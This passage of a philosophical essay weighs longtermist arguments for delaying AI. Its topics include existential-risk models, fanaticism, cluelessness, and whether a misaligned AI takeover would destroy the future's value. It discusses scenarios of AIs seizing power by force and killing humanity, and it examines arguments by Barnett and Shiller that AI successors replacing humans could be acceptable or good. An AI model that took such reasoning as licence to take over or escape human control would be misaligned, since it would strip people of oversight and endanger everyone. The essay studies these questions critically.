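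Thorstad takes an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. In the model, as people grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose in a catastrophe. A society that allocated its resources optimally would therefore move more workers and research into safety. If safety work is effective enough, existential risk rises at first and then falls towards zero.

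Thorstad doubts that the model fits the dangers that worry longtermists most. Consumption drives the risk in the model, while the danger from AI or engineered diseases comes from the technology itself. Safety research can also create new dangers. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids from the Earth could let someone steer one towards it. And governments may spend far less on safety than they should according to the model, because each country pays for its own efforts while the whole world benefits.

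Settling other planets would protect humanity against some disasters, since an asteroid is very unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession. But Ord puts all natural existential risk at one in ten thousand over the next century. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a superintelligence able to take over the Earth. Colonies many light years apart might have time to prepare for an attack, but humanity won't have them for thousands of years. Even Rendall, one of Thorstad's critics, suspects in *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024) that humanity will not survive in the long run without "a real game-changer".

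### Falling populations and digital minds

A future without catastrophe could also contain far fewer people than longtermists expect. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) illustrates the argument he defends with an estimate of 10^52 future people. Such figures estimate how many people the universe could support, and Thorstad objects that they are little help in predicting how many children people will choose to have.

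He cites two chapters from *Essays on Longtermism*, which he edited with Jacob Barrett and Greaves. In one, Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that only twenty to thirty billion more people will ever be born if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman. Each percentage point of extinction risk would then mean an expected loss of at most 300 million births, or a little over two years of births at today's rate. In the other, Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden argue that a war or famine in the coming decades could reduce the number of future people by a tenth or a hundredth as much as extinction would.

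These projections cover only biological humans. Thorstad accepts that digital minds designed to value expansion might come much closer to filling the available space. So AI could make the future large as well as safe.

### Protection by aligned superintelligence

The researcher Carl Shulman, quoted in the EA Forum's *Time of perils*, thinks existential risk will quite probably approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. Some of his seven reasons concern better defences against disease and nuclear winter. Two others are that aligned AI could block misaligned AI, and that AI police could enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. One generation could then set up the protection without persuading 100,000 later ones to maintain it, though it might also make bad policies permanent.

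Thorstad has not tried to refute this argument. In 2022, he limited his doubts to arguments that don't appeal to AI, and in a note to *High risk, low reward* he says the questions about AI are too difficult to address in one paper. In a podcast interview with Pierson and Gibert (*#18 David Thorstad*), he said the longest written defence he could find was a forum comment of one or two paragraphs. He thinks forecasts on such questions mostly reflect noise and forecasters' shared biases.

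That is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts, and Shulman states each of his reasons in only one sentence. But it is no reason to think aligned superintelligence would fail to protect people.

The case for caution may therefore depend on eventually building the technology that people want to delay. Suppose that without superintelligence the risk stays at 10% per century, which gives the future an expected length of nine centuries. Suppose that building superintelligence has a 90% chance of causing extinction and otherwise leads to ten million safe centuries. Building it then gives an expected future of a million centuries, which is far better than never building it, despite the risk. But raising the chance of success from 10% to 11% adds another 100,000 expected centuries, so a delay that achieved this would be well worthwhile. If aligned AI is the only way out of the time of perils,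 the argument for delay also counts against a permanent ban.

Someone can consistently think that AI is both very dangerous and the best hope of safety, since an AI that could police the world for a billion years could presumably also conquer it. But an AI that could conquer the world might not be able to police it for that long, because killing everyone once may be much easier than protecting them forever. So someone could reasonably fear AI and also doubt that it would ever end the danger. On the constant-risk model, that person should value each percentage point at only a few years or decades.

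Fear of AI can support a longer delay even if we don't expect AI to protect us from other dangers. If most of today's risk comes from the first deployment of superintelligence, it is largely a *transition risk*, which we face only once. For example, if AI accounts for 19 of the 20 percentage points and the remaining dangers stay at 1% per century, the risk will fall to 1% once superintelligence has been deployed safely. Each percentage point of transition risk avoided then adds about a century to humanity's expected future. This argument works only if the later dangers are that small and each new generation of AI does not bring a similar risk.

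### How confident people have to be that the danger will pass

The longtermist argument doesn't require certainty that the time of perils will end. *Extinction risk and longtermism* argues against Thorstad by quoting Beckstead, who says it would be overconfident to give either a very high or a very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years.

Commenters on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* tried to work out how likely the hypothesis of a short time of perils followed by lasting safety is, before considering any specific arguments for it. One pointed out that risk can't always have been as high as 20% per century, or humanity would almost certainly have died out. If it has risen recently, he thought, there was no strong reason to expect it to stay high rather than fall again. Another replied that risk might instead oscillate or wander at random, so high risk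 could easily persist. The first conceded that this might justify being 90% to 99.9% confident that the hypothesis is false, but rejected odds of 100,000 to one against it.

Even the least favourable of those figures leaves a 0.1% chance. If, in that case, the danger ended after this century and a billion years of safety followed, reducing the risk by one percentage point would add about 10,000 years in expectation.

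Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that people often accept that one of his objections lowers their estimate of the value of reducing existential risk by eight or nine orders of magnitude, but say their conclusion still holds. He replies that it may hold after any one of these concessions, but not after all of them together. This is a serious problem for the claim that reducing existential risk is vastly better than preventing malaria. The case for a short delay can withstand more of these concessions. If a ten-year delay cut the risk by one percentage point, it would be worthwhile unless one thought the chance of a billion years of safety afterwards was less than about one in a million.

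## Tiny probabilities and unpredictable long-run effects

Someone who thinks there is only a small chance of a billion years of safety can still find a ten-year delay worthwhile. Some critics object that this reasoning lets very unlikely outcomes decide what we do. Others object that nobody can foresee how a choice made now will affect the far future. These objections are separate, because a person could think it foolish to act on a tiny probability even if they knew it exactly, and someone willing to act on tiny probabilities might still not know which action to choose.

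### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines an unarmed mugger who asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which holds enough money to buy Pascal one happy day. In return, the mugger promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep this promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The expected gain is therefore 100 happy days, and he would give up only one, so he hands over the wallet. The problem doesn't depend on infinite values, since every number is finite.

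Pascal's mistake may be that he considers every promise equally likely to be kept, however extravagant. Earlier, when the mugger offers him only money, Pascal finds a promise of 2,000 times the wallet's contents much less believable than a promise of ten times. If his trust in the magic fell as fast as the promises grew, no promise would be big enough to tempt him. But this doesn't help him decide whether to take a long shot whose odds he knows.

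*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) considers that more general problem. Wilkinson defines *fanaticism* as the view that, for any certain good and any probability, however tiny, some finite good is large enough that a chance of getting it at that probability is better. Anyone who maximises expected value and accepts the total view must accept fanaticism, because on the total view value has no upper limit. In Wilkinson's example, a donor can either spend $2,000 on bednets and save one life for certain, or fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future and might allow good lives to continue forever. Even if the research had a one in 10^100 chance of succeeding, it would have higher expected value than the bednets. Wilkinson finds this intuitively wrong, but he thinks we should accept it because the alternatives are worse.

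### What it costs to refuse

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with 99.9% probability. He then offers a hundred years with a probability another 0.1% lower, and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and barely lowers the odds, so each looks like an excellent deal. After 50,000 swaps, the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of living for 10^50,000 years, and dies that night.

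There are only three ways to respond. Under *reckless* theories, which are nearly the same as fanatical ones, every swap is worth making. Under *timid* theories, at least one is not, so at some point no prize is large enough to make up for a tiny drop in its probability. The third response is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Timidity is easiest to justify if the value of extra happy years has an upper limit. Suppose that 10^10 happy years comes very close to this limit, and compare two coin flips. The first gives either 10^10 happy years or an hour of misery. The second gives either 10^80 happy years or an hour and one second of misery. A timid person has to prefer the first, because the extra second of misery matters more to them than the extra happy years.

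Ignoring very small probabilities creates other problems. Any outcome has a tiny probability if we describe it in enough detail, so a careless version of this rule would have us ignore everything. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this by ignoring only the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. But then creating 10^80 lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it. The rule also still allows long shots, since with a threshold of 0.00001, a large enough prize with a probability of 0.000011 beats any certain good.

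One of Wilkinson's arguments against rejecting fanaticism concerns the Bronze Age Indus Valley civilisation. On the total view, the value of the world includes everything good that happened there, and we don't know how much that was. Someone who rejects fanaticism might think a guaranteed small good is at least as good as a tiny chance of a vast one. If she is uncertain enough about the Indus Valley, the small good will hardly change her chance of reaching any given total value. The long shot might then give her a better chance of reaching every total, so she has to prefer it. But if she studied the Indus Valley until she knew exactly how good life there had been, she would stop preferring the long shot whatever she discovered. Wilkinson finds it deeply irrational that she would need years of archaeology to reach a verdict she can already predict.

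Accepting fanaticism also has unwelcome consequences. Beckstead and Thomas show that reckless people can face a gamble that they prefer to every one of its possible prizes, so whatever they won, they would swap it for another go. Recklessness also leads to an obsession with infinity, because any chance of an infinite good will seem better than any finite good. A future civilisation with such values might give up a utopia to look for infinite value, and keep looking even as it became more certain that there was none. Beckstead and Thomas find all of these options "deeply unpalatable" and, unlike Wilkinson, don't choose between them.

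### Whether delaying AI is a long shot

Some longtermist arguments resemble Pascal's mugging. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a mugger in a pub asks for a pint of beer, relying on the realistic but infinitesimal chance that an everyday action could affect humanity's future. Bostrom's claim that reducing risk by 10^-20 could be worth more than a billion lives has a similar form.

A worldwide delay in AI might affect the risk far more than that. If it would lower the risk of human extinction by two percentage points, governments that could agree on one would not be acting on a tiny probability, since people buy insurance against much less likely disasters.

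If a single campaigner has a one in a million chance of bringing the delay about, her work reduces the risk by only two in 100 million. But about eight billion people are alive today, so even that would save 160 of them in expectation, before counting any deaths the delay might cause. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares such cases to voting. Few people think that voters are victims of Pascal's mugging, even though one vote rarely decides an election.

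Tiny probabilities can still affect the argument because the future could be very long. Someone who ignored the small chance of a billion years of safety would have to judge a delay by shorter futures. They could still support waiting ten years to cut the risk by a whole percentage point if they expected later risk to fall to 1% per century. But they could no longer defend a ten-year delay that raised the chance of success by only one in 100 million.

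### Cluelessness

The philosophers Greaves and Mogensen have both written about the problem of *cluelessness*, which would remain even if everyone agreed about long shots. Almost anything we do has effects that spread for centuries. If a driver stops for coffee, she changes the traffic behind her, which changes when some couples get home and therefore which children they have. One of those children might become a tyrant and another might prevent a tyranny, but the driver has no reason to think that stopping makes either more likely, so she can reasonably treat the two possibilities as cancelling out.

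Delaying AI is harder to assess because there are specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects. Researchers might use the time to make AI safer, or the delay might let a less careful developer take the lead. These possibilities don't cancel out just because we can't tell which is more important.

Some philosophers think that in such cases we should use a range of probabilities. Suppose that, as far as anyone can tell, a delay might change existential risk by anything from a fall of two percentage points to a rise of one. On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of 10^14 future lives, its expected effect ranges from saving two trillion lives to losing one trillion. If we can call an option better only when it is better across the whole range, neither delay nor speed is better. This would still be true if we learned that speed would save an extra billion people alive today. According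 to Beckstead and Thomas, Mogensen's work raises the worry that almost any option may then be permissible.

This kind of cluelessness weakens the longtermist case for delay but does not support the case for speed. It also makes it hard to decide based on near-term effects alone, because the unknown long-run effects are still part of the comparison.

### How quickly a difference fades

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney tests a version of the worry that doesn't depend on imprecise probabilities. He grants the total view, precise probabilities and that we should maximise expected value, and asks whether efforts to help the far future still do more good than ordinary charity. Many such efforts aim to move the world into a lasting better state. This is worth much only if the better state persists and the world would otherwise have stayed in the worse one. If another country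 would have introduced the same reform ten years later, the reform makes only a ten-year difference.

Tarsney's model represents this with *nullifying events*, after which it no longer matters whether the original effort succeeded. For example, people might prevent extinction now, but a later war might destroy civilisation anyway. Or humanity might die out, and another intelligent species might later evolve on Earth or arrive from elsewhere. The accessible universe would then contain a civilisation again, so the earlier extinction would no longer make a difference on his measure.

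Suppose that nullifying events happen at a constant yearly rate r. The chance that none has happened after t years is then:

e^(−rt)

If a benefit has a constant chance r of ending each year, then in a steady world that never expands beyond Earth, its expected total over all future years is proportional to 1/r. If r is one in a thousand, the benefit lasts a thousand years on average.

Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. Extrapolating from the charity evaluator GiveWell's estimates, he assumes that a good public health programme would provide 10,000 years of healthy life. The alternative is to reduce existential risk, for example through research on pandemics. If the research cuts the chance of extinction by one in ten billion, and ten billion people would be alive at any time, it provides one expected year of healthy life for every year that the difference lasts. To match the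 health programme, r, the yearly chance that a later event wipes out the difference, has to be no more than one in 10,000.

His other model assumes that humanity eventually settles space, so that the potential value of civilisation grows with the cube of time. In a simplified version of this, the total is proportional to:

∫ t³ × e^(−rt) dt = 6 / r⁴

Cutting the rate r from one in a thousand to one in a million now makes the effort a trillion times more valuable, compared with only a thousand times in the steady world. So even for someone who is 99.9% sure of the higher rate, nearly all the expected value comes from the 0.1% chance of the lower one.

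This helps explain Tarsney's mixed conclusion. If we maximise expected value and are willing to rely on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs, the case for longtermism "looks robust". But on some plausible views about the world, most of its advantage over ordinary charity comes from such probabilities. So uncertainty about how long our effects will last can strengthen the expected-value argument while making it depend more on fanaticism.

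### Why make an exception for AI?

In January 2026, Matthew Barnett used the unpredictability of the far future to argue against delaying AI. Housing experts have plenty of data but still disagree about what a policy will do over the next twenty or thirty years. Hardly anyone would start a devastating war, or agree to an operation, because of a calculation about the next billion years. He thinks the same standard should apply to AI, so we should judge a delay mainly by its effects on people alive now. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but reject a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because AI-driven medicine might have saved nearly a billion people who would die in the meantime.

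Longtermists can reply that extinction is unusual because it is permanent. The effects of a housing law become harder to trace as governments amend it and people move, but an extinct species doesn't recover. We can predict that there will be no humans in a million years if they all die this century, without knowing anything about the politics of the distant future. Barnett accepts this reasoning for an asteroid, though not for AIs that might replace us, so he can't be objecting that all predictions about the far future are worthless.

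But the reply covers extinction more securely than it covers delay. Suppose we give a 60% chance to a delay lowering the risk by two percentage points and a 40% chance to it raising the risk by two. The net effect is:

0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4 percentage points

If the chances were equal, the net effect would be zero. If they were reversed, the delay would add 0.4 points of risk. Each of these results matters more because extinction is permanent, but that permanence is not evidence of which one is right.

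To settle that, we have to predict what governments, companies and researchers would do over the next decade or two. This is more like forecasting housing policy than forecasting the next billion years, but it is still difficult. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of experts' political predictions approached chance when they looked about five years ahead, although Tarsney points out that it remained significantly better than chance.

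Barnett's ten-year example is also open to question even if the future is much shorter than a billion years. Suppose the delay deprives a billion people of 40 years of life each, or 40 billion years in total. If it lowers the risk of extinction by 0.4 percentage points and ten billion people would be alive at any time, it adds 40 million expected years of life for every year that the difference in the chance of survival lasts. On the total view, the gain would equal the loss after a thousand years. If AI would have let each of those billion people live for another thousand years, the difference would have to last for 25,000 years. Someone who expects existential risk to stay high in every century could reasonably doubt that it would last that long.

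### Aversion to risk

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has argued that a risk-averse supporter of the total view might not favor reducing the risk of extinction. Survival makes both wonderful and terrible futures possible, and someone who gives extra weight to bad outcomes might find that the terrible ones matter more.

Lara Buchak's theory of *risk-weighted expected utility*, which Beckstead and Thomas discuss, provides a way to calculate the value of a risky option. It starts with the value of the worst outcome, then adds the gain from each step up to a better outcome, multiplied by a function of the chance of doing at least that well. For a risk-averse person, this function could be the square of the chance, so a 50% chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter of its value.

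Suppose that a good future is worth 100, a bad one is worth −100, and extinction is worth zero. There might also be a middling future, perhaps a small civilisation that never leaves Earth, whose value is close to zero by comparison. If humanity survives, the chance of a good future is 20% and the chance of a bad one is 10%. The risk-weighted value is then:

−100 + 100 × (chance of avoiding a bad future)² + 100 × (chance of a good future)²

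The table compares halving the risk of extinction with halving the chance of a bad future.

| | Extinction | Bad future | Middling future | Good future | Expected value | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 10% | 9% | 63% | 18% | 9 | −13.95 |
| Halve the risk of extinction | 5% | 9.5% | 66.5% | 19% | 9.5 | −14.49 |
| Halve the chance of a bad future | 10% | 4.5% | 67.5% | 18% | 13.5 | −5.56 |

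Halving the risk of extinction raises the expected value but makes the prospect worse for the risk-averse person. This result disappears if the chance of a bad future, given survival, is below about 4% and the other numbers are unchanged.

The last row supports Greaves and MacAskill's view that risk aversion strengthens the longtermist case, provided that the measures they recommend prevent terrible futures as well as extinction. But this kind of risk aversion doesn't remove the problem of fanaticism. It treats a one in a million chance as one in a trillion, and if value has no limit, a large enough prize will still outweigh any certain good.

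For a risk-averse person, the case for delaying AI therefore depends on what kind of catastrophe the delay would prevent. She might not want a delay that reduced only the risk of extinction, such as one that prevented an AI from killing everyone and then shutting down. But she would have more reason than someone who simply maximises expected value to support a delay that prevented an AI from filling the galaxy with suffering.

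## Whether an AI takeover would destroy the value of the future

How much long-term value an AI takeover would destroy depends on what it would leave behind, and this matters even to people who are not risk-averse. An asteroid that ended all intelligent life on Earth would leave nothing, but a misaligned AI might settle other star systems and fill them with new minds. If those minds lived well, much of the future's value would survive.

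*AI Successors Worth Creating?* names the roboticist Hans Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky among those who suggested decades ago that artificial successors to humanity could be desirable. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* compares how three positions would judge extinction by a misaligned superintelligence. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of how it happens, so the only harm would be the killing. Pro-extinctionists think a world without humans would be better. On further-loss views, which most longtermists hold, the absence of later generations is an additional loss. An AI civilisation is a problem mainly for further-loss views, because it might make that additional loss much smaller.

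### Barnett's replacement argument

In February 2025, Barnett based an objection to delay on the difference between AI and asteroids. It has four steps:

1. The astronomical waste argument puts safety ahead of speed because a catastrophe would lose nearly all future value.
2. An AI takeover need not cause that loss, since AIs could build a civilisation of their own across the galaxies.
3. An impartial utilitarian cares about wellbeing whatever kind of being has it, and so has no basic reason to favour humans as a species.
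4. The usual case for delay therefore needs a further premise, which is that an AI civilisation would be worth less than a human one.

Barnett compares an AI takeover to the ordinary replacement of one generation by another, in which everyone alive also dies and others carry on civilisation. He agrees that killing everyone now alive would be terrible, but he counts this as a harm to eight billion people and weighs it against how faster AI development could benefit them. A commenter replied that children inherit their parents' genes and culture, so each generation shares most of its values with the next, while an AI might share very few.

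Barnett also tests how much people care about the human species itself. In one scenario, everyone alive enjoys a hundred years in utopia and then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens settle the world. In the other, everyone has two hellish years and a painful death, and new humans replace them. He expects most people to prefer the first. They probably would, but the scenarios differ so much for people alive now that this preference is little evidence of how much they care who succeeds them. A fairer test would give everyone the same hundred years in both scenarios and change only who came next.

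*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (Barnett, 2024) applies similar reasoning to research on aligning AI, and concludes that on the total view its value is "plausibly approximately neutral". So if the argument works, it weakens the longtermist case for safety research as well as the case for delay. (Barnett still supports the research, because it protects people alive today.)

In January 2026, he argued that even if AIs had no conscious experience, a delay would achieve little in the long run if it only postponed an inevitable transition to an AI-controlled world. In his view, supporters of a delay would also have to show that it would permanently put the world on a better course.

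That demand is fair, but a delay could meet it without keeping biological humans in charge forever. If a takeover is permanent, it matters permanently which AI takes over, or whether people instead hand power to systems they have chosen. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, points out that people on both sides can hope for a universe eventually full of valuable AI minds. They disagree about whether to hand the universe to whatever AI we can build today or keep the chance to think first.

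Barnett's first three steps seem right, and the fourth follows from them. Anyone who supports delay on the total view needs to explain why an AI civilisation would be less valuable, but doesn't need to show that it would have no value.

### How much worse the AI's future has to be

Let a good human-led future be worth 1 and an empty universe 0, and let s be the value of a future after an AI takeover. The earlier formula for the value of cutting the risk of takeover by r, r × (H − M), then becomes:

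r × (1 − s)

Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a full point when s is 0 and a tenth of a point when s is 0.9. A tenth of a point is still equivalent to 10^21 lives on Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10^24 future lives, and to 100 billion lives on their restricted estimate.

Christiano guessed that an unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms would recover about a quarter of the expected value that people lose by building it (s ≈ 0.25). He thought further reflection could lower his guess to zero or raise it above 90%.

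The table shows how long a delay would be worth accepting if it cut the risk of takeover from 10% to 9% and had no other effect on risk. It assumes that the future would produce value at a steady rate for a billion years.

| What the AI's future is like | s | Value of cutting the risk by one point | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| As bad as the human-led future is good | −1 | 2 points | 24 million years |
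| No conscious beings | 0 | 1 point | 11 million years |
| Christiano's guess | 0.25 | 0.75 points | 8 million years |
| Nearly as good | 0.9 | 0.1 points | 1 million years |
| Almost exactly as good | 0.99 | 0.01 points | 100,000 years |
| Slightly better | 1.1 | −0.1 points | None |

On these assumptions, a ten-year delay would be a mistake only if s were above about 0.999999. Barnett's conclusion therefore requires the expected value of an AI civilisation to match that of a human-led one almost exactly, or exceed it.

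A high s weakens the case for delay more when waiting creates other dangers. Suppose a delay removes one percentage point of takeover risk but adds x points of risk from a nuclear war that would leave nothing behind. Its net value in percentage points is 1 − s − x, so it is worthwhile only if x is less than 1 − s. That limit is one point if a takeover would leave a worthless universe (s = 0), but only a tenth of a point if s is 0.9. People who think well of AI successors should therefore worry more than others about the other dangers of a pause.

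### Whether anyone would be there to enjoy it

One reason to expect a low s is that the AIs might not be conscious. Bostrom's example of a flawed realisation was a rich society of machines without conscious experience, which he has called "a Disneyland with no children". On a hedonistic version of the total view, in which only experiences have value, such a society would be worth no more than an empty universe.

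*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* gives the best reply. Octopuses and humans are probably both conscious, but their last common ancestor was a flatworm that lived over 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in such different nervous systems, it may arise in most sophisticated minds. Several leading theories also explain consciousness by how a system processes information. According to global workspace theory, for example, a mental state is conscious when many parts of the mind can use it at once, and a computer could work this way. Such a mind could be conscious even if its builders didn't intend it and its goals were strange, so a civilisation of paperclip makers might enjoy making paperclips.

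This is a good reason not to assume that AIs would be unconscious, but it is far from proof that they would be conscious. Octopuses and humans both have neurons and bodies to keep alive, and an AI might get equally good results in a different way. There is no accepted test for whether an AI is conscious.

Since s is an average over all possibilities, even moderate doubt lowers it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the AI's civilisation would contain no experience. For s to reach 1, that civilisation would have to be about 43% better than a human-led one in the remaining cases.

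Barnett can answer that the same doubt applies to a human-led future, which might also run mostly on AI labour. Whoever was in charge, companies would build the minds that did the work most cheaply, conscious or not. But a takeover by unconscious machines would leave nobody to choose otherwise, whereas people who kept control could reserve some of the universe for biological humans, or put off creating huge digital populations until they understood consciousness better.

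Some utilitarians care about satisfied preferences instead of experiences, and Barnett leans towards this view. On this view, AIs with complex goals might matter morally even if they aren't conscious. A critic asked whether a thermostat or a plant that grows towards the light has preferences. Barnett thinks advanced AI will clearly have richer preferences than either, but philosophers haven't settled whether such preferences would matter morally in a being that has no experiences.

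### What the AIs would want

AIs could be conscious and still create very little value. Christiano distinguishes beings whose welfare matters from beings whose goals we would be glad to see achieved. A conscious AI could deserve kind treatment, but letting it decide what to do with the galaxies might be a disaster.

People who trust AI successors often think of them as our children, whose strange new art we might learn to admire. Christiano thinks comparing AIs to corporations is just as accurate, and imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of something like profit. He also worries that companies will design AIs to seem sympathetic, so a system with empty goals could seem more human than humans do.

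Barnett replies that developers will probably train advanced AIs largely on human writing, so their goals are unlikely to be random. He adds that even arbitrary goals can bring satisfaction to whoever has them. He sees little moral difference between a person's wish for a luxury watch and an AI's wish for a paperclip, and expects most consciousness in either future to be a by-product of economic activity.

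One commenter on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* thinks this overlooks the main source of value. Computers designed to support wonderful lives could produce far more value than computers doing economic work, so the important question is who would build them on purpose. Suppose resources used this way produce 1,000 units of value each and all other resources produce one. If humans devote a tenth of their resources to such computers, the human-led future averages 100.9 units. The table shows what s would then be.

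| Share of resources the AIs use to create value on purpose | Average value per unit of resources | s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 11 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 100.9 | 1 |
| 20% | 200.8 | 2 |

The commenter suspects that altruistic humans could get a larger share of resources than their share of the population. If a tenth of people wanted computing power for moral purposes and the rest mostly wanted status goods, such as land on Earth, the altruists could buy most of the computing power cheaply.

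But the table also shows how the argument could support a takeover. Few people are total utilitarians, and humans mostly create other conscious beings, such as farm animals, to use them. Barnett therefore thinks that AIs trained on human moral ideas could be more utilitarian than humans are.

The main recent evidence on AI values is how current models behave. In his January 2026 post, Barnett wrote that they seem ethical and thoughtful in the vast majority of conversations, and that he saw no evidence that this was a deception. This counts against the idea that trained systems have random goals, but good behaviour in conversation is weak evidence of what a system would do with unchecked power.

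The question also concerns only the AIs that would actually take over, and these are unlikely to be typical. Suppose half of all powerful AIs would care about the wellbeing of others, and that these are a tenth as likely as the rest to seize power by force. If an AI did seize power, the chance that it cared would be:

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 9%

If an AI killed eight billion people, that would be strong evidence that it did not value their lives. The evidence would not be conclusive, since a ruthless utilitarian AI might kill everyone to make room for happier beings. But it is still a reason to expect worse values from AIs that take power than from AIs in general.

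### Suffering and other ways to do worse than nothing

An AI that cared about nobody's wellbeing could also create suffering on a huge scale. Researchers studying this danger note that pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour, and that all vertebrates can probably feel it. A superintelligence might therefore find it most efficient to build workers that could feel pain. Humans evolved empathy partly because they had to cooperate, and a superintelligence with no equals would not need it for that.

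Even a small chance of this would lower s a great deal. If there were a 5% chance that the AI's future would be ten times as bad as a human-led one is good, and a 95% chance that the two would be equally valuable, s would be 0.45.

Pain might not be the most efficient signal for artificial workers, though, and simple workers might be unable to feel it. A human-led future might also contain vast numbers of suffering digital workers. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if we create AIs whose interests matter, it will be extremely hard to keep control of them without mistreating them. The prospect of such suffering therefore supports delay only if AIs in power would create more of it than humans would.

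Even if it caused no suffering, an AI takeover could be worse than a nuclear war that killed every human. Another of Christiano's readers pointed out that an expanding AI with no moral value might occupy planets where alien life would otherwise have flourished, while a nuclear war would not affect those planets.

### Whether humans would choose better

The remaining premise is that humans would come to use the future well if they had time to reflect. This could be true even if present human values aren't good, because people who stayed in control could become wiser, take advice from much more intelligent AIs, and correct some of their mistakes. One commenter argued that other people who reflect carefully are more likely than an AI to reach conclusions he would accept, because their starting point is closer to his.

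Barnett objects that this argument assumes its conclusion. He suggests replacing "human values" with "North American values" in such arguments to see whether they still sound impartial. His critics answer that any judgment about a future relies on some set of values, and that humans came up with utilitarianism too. Both sides have a point. Someone who values only total wellbeing can't simply assume that human values would produce more of it, but someone who also values friendship or art has a further reason to prefer successors who care about those things.

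Human reflection might also go badly. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad find it far from obvious that AIs should follow human preferences, since some humans are sociopaths and sadists. A human-led future could be run by the most ruthless people.

The philosopher Derek Shiller argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* that we should choose to be replaced by artificial beings. He holds that we have strong moral reason to make life much better for future generations when this requires little sacrifice from us, even if it changes who those generations are. Evolution shaped humans to survive and reproduce, and left us prone to illness, cruelty and desires we can't satisfy. Once we can design artificial beings who would live much better lives and use resources more efficiently, he argues, the decent thing is to let humanity gradually die out and leave those resources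 to them.

He answers several objections. If some struggle makes life better, we could give artificial beings the right amount of it, which is unlikely to be the amount humans happen to have. Enhancing humans instead would probably be harder than designing new beings. If diversity matters, artificial beings could vary more than humans do, and a small human population could remain.

If Shiller is right, s could be well above 1 for some successors, and preventing their arrival would be a mistake. But he assumes we could give these beings whatever traits we wanted and leave out our worst ones. He also rules out forcing replacement on people who don't want it. A takeover by misaligned AI would be forced, and nobody would have chosen the AI's goals. His argument therefore doesn't support rushing, and it could support a delay in which people learned how to design better successors.

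Christiano agrees that some unaligned AIs might be good successors. He would call an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than accept a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction, which implies an s above 0.9. His example is a civilisation that evolved inside a detailed computer simulation of Earth. But he would still prefer an aligned AI to one that was probably a good successor, because an aligned AI would leave humanity free to decide later.

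### Whether ignorance favours waiting

Barnett thinks we know so little about future AI values that an AI civilisation could as easily be better as worse than a human one. He says the argument for waiting because AI values might be bad is matched by an equal and opposite argument that waiting might entrench human values worse than those AIs would have had. He also objects to deciding on the basis of a slight advantage, such as a 51% chance that delay is better. He argues that doing this in other areas would have us constantly changing strategy in response to fragile evidence.

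Even if he is right that the two futures have the same expected value, it may be better to wait. Suppose a human-led future is worth 1, and an AI-led one is equally likely to be worth 0 or 2. Handing over power today and keeping it forever then both have an expected value of 1. But if people found out which kind of AI they had before deciding, they could hand over power to the good kind and keep it from the bad kind:

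0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5

The advice would not have to be very reliable. If it were right only 60% of the time, a handover it recommended would be worth 1.2 on average, and the expected value of waiting would be 1.1. That gain of 0.1 is ten million times the loss from starting ten years late.

Waiting has this advantage because people who keep control can still hand it to a superintelligence later, but probably couldn't take it back afterward. The argument requires that they learn something useful while waiting and act on it, so the gain would disappear if they would refuse to hand over power whatever they discovered. Assuming the advice was right 60% of the time, the gain would also disappear if waiting entrenched worse human values and made the human-led future more than a fifth worse.

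So this argument would give little support to a delay during which nobody studied AI consciousness or AI values. Christiano thought people had done very little work on which AIs would make good successors, even compared with the small amount they had done on alignment.

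## When waiting lowers total existential risk

Waiting to learn which AIs would make good successors is worthwhile only if civilisation survives the wait. A pause that made AI safer would also leave the world exposed for longer to nuclear war, engineered diseases and other dangers that an aligned superintelligence might have reduced. Longtermists have to count these dangers too, because most existential catastrophes would destroy much the same future, whatever caused them.

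### State risk and transition risk

*State risk* builds up for as long as the world stays in a given condition. For example, every year in which several countries keep large nuclear arsenals adds to the chance of a nuclear war. A *transition risk*, such as the one from first deploying superintelligence, does not build up in this way. (Some writers call this a step risk.)

Delay can lower a transition risk, but state risk accumulates in the meantime. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Each day without an operation brings a small chance of death, while the operation brings a much larger chance all at once. Waiting makes sense if a better surgeon will soon be available, but not if the patient will probably die first.

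Suppose a ten-year delay would cut the existential risk from AI from 10% to 8%, but the world would run a 3% risk of some other existential catastrophe during those years. The chance of avoiding catastrophe would be 90% without the delay and about 89% (0.97 × 0.92) with it. The delay would slightly raise total existential risk even though it made AI safer.

### The best date to launch

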